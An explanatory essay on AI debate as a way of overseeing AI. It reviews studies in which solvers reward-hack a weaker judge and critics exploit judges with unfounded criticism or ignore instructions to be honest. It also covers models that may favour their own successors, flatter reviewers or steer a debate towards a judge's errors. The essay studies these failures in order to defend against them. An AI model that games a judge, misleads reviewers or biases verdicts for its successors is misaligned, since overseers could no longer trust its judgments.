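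In a hypothetical example, a model attempts 100 mathematics problems and gets 60 right. Early in training, the judge accepts 54 of the right solutions and 8 of the wrong ones. Later, it accepts all 60 right solutions and 36 wrong ones. The approval rate has risen from 62% to 96%, but the model still gets only 60 problems right.

The Matthews correlation coefficient measures the damage to the judge. It is

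(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP and FP are the right and wrong solutions the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the wrong and right solutions it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores 0. In this example the score falls from 0.71 to 0.25.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used this measure at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model to solve hard mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In one version, the solver only had to convince the judge. In the other, the same model also played a critic, which was rewarded more when the judge rejected the solution.

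Without the critic, the judge became steadily less reliable, and the solver's accuracy fell even as its approval rose. Adding the critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and kept accuracy near its peak. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when the researchers trained the model on the correct answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

The two-point gain is small and comes from only four training runs with the critic and three without. The stability matters more, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

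This success depended on limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will likely lead debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrain them. But the limit also stops the critic from explaining subtle errors fully.

One prompt asked the critic to be honest and confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely confirmed them, and it behaved the same way as a critic told to make the strongest case against the solution. Laboratories therefore shouldn't assume that telling an AI participant to be fair will outweigh what training has rewarded.

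Kenton and colleagues compare their results with an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker AI judge. In that experiment the solver became more accurate too, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with unfounded criticism, and this got worse during training. The two experiments used different models and problems of different difficulty, so it is unclear why the judge was exploited less in Kenton and colleagues' experiment.

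A panel reviewing an alignment proposal needs the verdict itself, so it can't accept an unreliable judge, though a developer who only wants better solutions might.

A model trained in ways that teach it to exploit a judge on other subjects could do the same in a discussion of alignment. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, the solver's ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than its mathematical ability did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across questions. They did not test whether the effect extends to discussions of alignment.

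### Judging one's own successors

An AI system can appear to have a stake in the outcome of a review. Anthropic has asked Claude models to comment on the constitution that will govern later models. Kenton and colleagues describe a natural path for AI development in which each generation of models judges the next. A model might also review a proposal that another copy of it wrote.

Self-preference is a bias towards one's own work, and researchers can measure it without knowing its cause. Suppose a model rates proposals written by its own family at 7.5 out of 10 and other proposals at 6.5, while experts who don't know who wrote the proposals rate both groups at 6.0. The model overrates its family's proposals by 1.5 points and the others by 0.5, so its self-preference is 1 point. Without the expert ratings, researchers couldn't rule out that the model's family writes better proposals.

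Some developers train a model on its own verdicts about answers, without giving it a correct answer for comparison. This works only if the verdicts track correctness. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) found that they don't do so reliably, and that the training can make answers more convincing without making them more correct. This is a good reason not to let a model be the only check on its own work, but it doesn't show that the model would prefer its own work to equally good work from another model.

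Sycophancy towards the people on the panel is a different bias. Kenton and colleagues list it among the behaviours that judges often reward by mistake. In the earlier panel, a researcher could test for it by telling Model A that Dana supports the honesty plan in half the trials and that she opposes it in the other half. If Model A's estimate drops from 70% to 45% when it is told that she opposes the plan, and the evidence is the same, the model is partly repeating her opinion and its vote would count her view twice.

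The idea that a model would choose its arguments strategically, to get lenient rules for its successors, is a further assumption. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI system with the wrong goals could try to influence the people who audit it, but their experiments didn't test this, since their AI systems were prompted to argue for a position.

Kenton and colleagues came closer by telling the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and the solver reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. When they also told the critic to mislead a weakened judge, training did not correct the critic, and the judge's verdicts got worse. They call this a mild test, because a model that stops following an instruction might still pursue a goal it learned in training.

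A better test would keep the proposal the same and change only whom it governs. Researchers could tell a model that the rules will apply to its own successors, to a competitor's models or to an old system that nobody uses. If the model approved flawed rules only for its successors, that would be evidence of a bias in their favour. It wouldn't prove that the model was acting strategically, since it could be imitating people who defend their own group.

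### Opponents and other model families

Adding an AI participant to argue the other side has the most experimental support of any remedy. Kenton and colleagues tested it, as did Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), who used ten programming questions in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*. When they chose the solution the judge rated highest from larger sets, of up to 20, the judge accepted more solutions but fewer were right. Adding a critic removed this effect. Also selecting for more convincing critiques improved accuracy only slightly, and the gains were not statistically significant.

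Letting the solver reply to the critic can also help. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. With this weaker judge, the reply kept the judge more reliable and made the solver almost as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no reply. The reply made no difference with the normal judge.

An opponent doesn't always help. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic is useful only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou report a negative result for a trained version of prover-estimator debate, even though they designed the rewards to follow the theory. A critic may also know the answer but fail to convey it. Kenton and colleagues trained their critic to recognise wrong solutions, but it was slow to learn how to convince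 the judge of the right verdict.

If the opponent is a copy of the same model, it also shares any stake in the result. Carro and colleagues cite a 2025 paper titled *AI Debaters Are More Persuasive When Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, which shares several authors with their study. If two copies of Claude favour a plan for Claude's successors, the copy assigned to oppose it may argue less well. The debate would look balanced, but people would hear a weaker case against the plan.

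A model from another developer avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but it may still have the same blind spots, since models from different families share many errors. A reader commenting on *When does debate help a weak judge* suggested that critics and judges from the same family might miss the same mistakes. The researchers thought this was probably right but hadn't yet tested it.

Carro and colleagues' AI-only panels provide some evidence for mixing model families. In panels of seven copies of Claude, minority judges who started with the right answer gave it up 17% of the time, while those who started with the wrong answer corrected it 9% of the time. In mixed panels of seven, the figures were 11% and 28%, so discussion moved minority judges towards the truth more often than away from it. The judges' different personas may also have contributed.

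### Hidden authors and early verdicts

Hiding who wrote a proposal should reduce favouritism towards a known author, but the experiments above did not test this directly. Hiding the author may not work well for AI systems, which could recognise their own style. A laboratory can check by asking the model to guess which of two proposals came from its own model family. If it is right about half the time, the author is well hidden.

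Hiding authorship does little to reduce persuasion. Participants in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues didn't know whether they were talking to an AI system, and the AI systems still persuaded them more. Revealing the author may not help either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive.

Recording people's verdicts before the discussion takes little effort and guards against the effect that Shi and colleagues observed, in which people's mistakes became more like the model's. But counting only those first verdicts would ignore anything people learned afterward, such as the test results that changed Dana's mind about the honesty plan.

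First verdicts also help a laboratory measure persuasion. Suppose a model argues for a flawed plan in front of 50 reviewers and against it in front of another 50. If 15 people in the first group switch to accepting the plan and 15 in the second switch to rejecting it, the model is equally persuasive on both sides. If only 3 switch to accepting it and 15 switch to rejecting it, the quality of the argument is affecting how many people the model persuades.

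### Whether a mixed jury is harder to exploit

In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper gives a theoretical argument that a diverse jury could reduce this risk but leaves open how well juries of people and AI systems would work.

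The danger is greatest when a debater can choose which claim the judge has to decide. Suppose a judge is wrong about 10% of claims, and a dishonest debater can steer the debate to any of 100 claims and knows which ones the judge gets wrong. It will almost always find one. Three judges with independent errors reach a wrong majority on only 2.8% of claims, but the chance that at least one of the 100 is among them is still

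1 − (1 − 0.028)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 94%.

The chance falls to about 9% with nine independent judges, but if the judges are nine copies of one model that always agree, it is as high as with a single judge. The nine models that Kohli tested were equivalent to only about two independent votes, so a jury like that would offer much less protection than its size suggests. People help to the extent that they make different mistakes from the models.

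Carro and colleagues found no significant benefit from having people deliberate with AI judges. But their debaters had to defend assigned statements and could not search for claims that the jury would get wrong. The experiment therefore measured how well juries do on average, whereas Voudouris, Witte and Akata are concerned with the worst case. Researchers could test the worst case by training debaters against a jury of people and AI judges and checking whether its verdicts become less reliable, as Kenton and colleagues did with a single judge.

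### People have biases and interests too

Removing the AI participants would not make a panel neutral. The human persuaders in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also changed people's minds, and a confident colleague could do the same in a review. Kenton and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2025), who found that training on human feedback can lead models to produce convincing but wrong answers. A model can therefore exploit a human judge much as it can exploit an AI judge.

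*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats human judgment as a function that takes a question and returns a probability for each possible answer. Asking more people can remove random errors, but not errors that most people share. If each person has a 70% chance of being right about a claim, a majority of 101 independent people will almost certainly be right. If each has a 40% chance, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. An AI participant that doesn't share the mistake could at least object to it.

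People can have a larger stake in the verdict than any AI system is known to have. A researcher may have spent two years on the proposal, and an employee may own shares in the company that wants to deploy the system. A laboratory can hide the author's name from people as well as from models, record everyone's verdict before the discussion, and ask reviewers with a conflict of interest to step aside. A human reviewer is easier to replace than an AI one, because only a few developers make AI systems that can review this kind of work.
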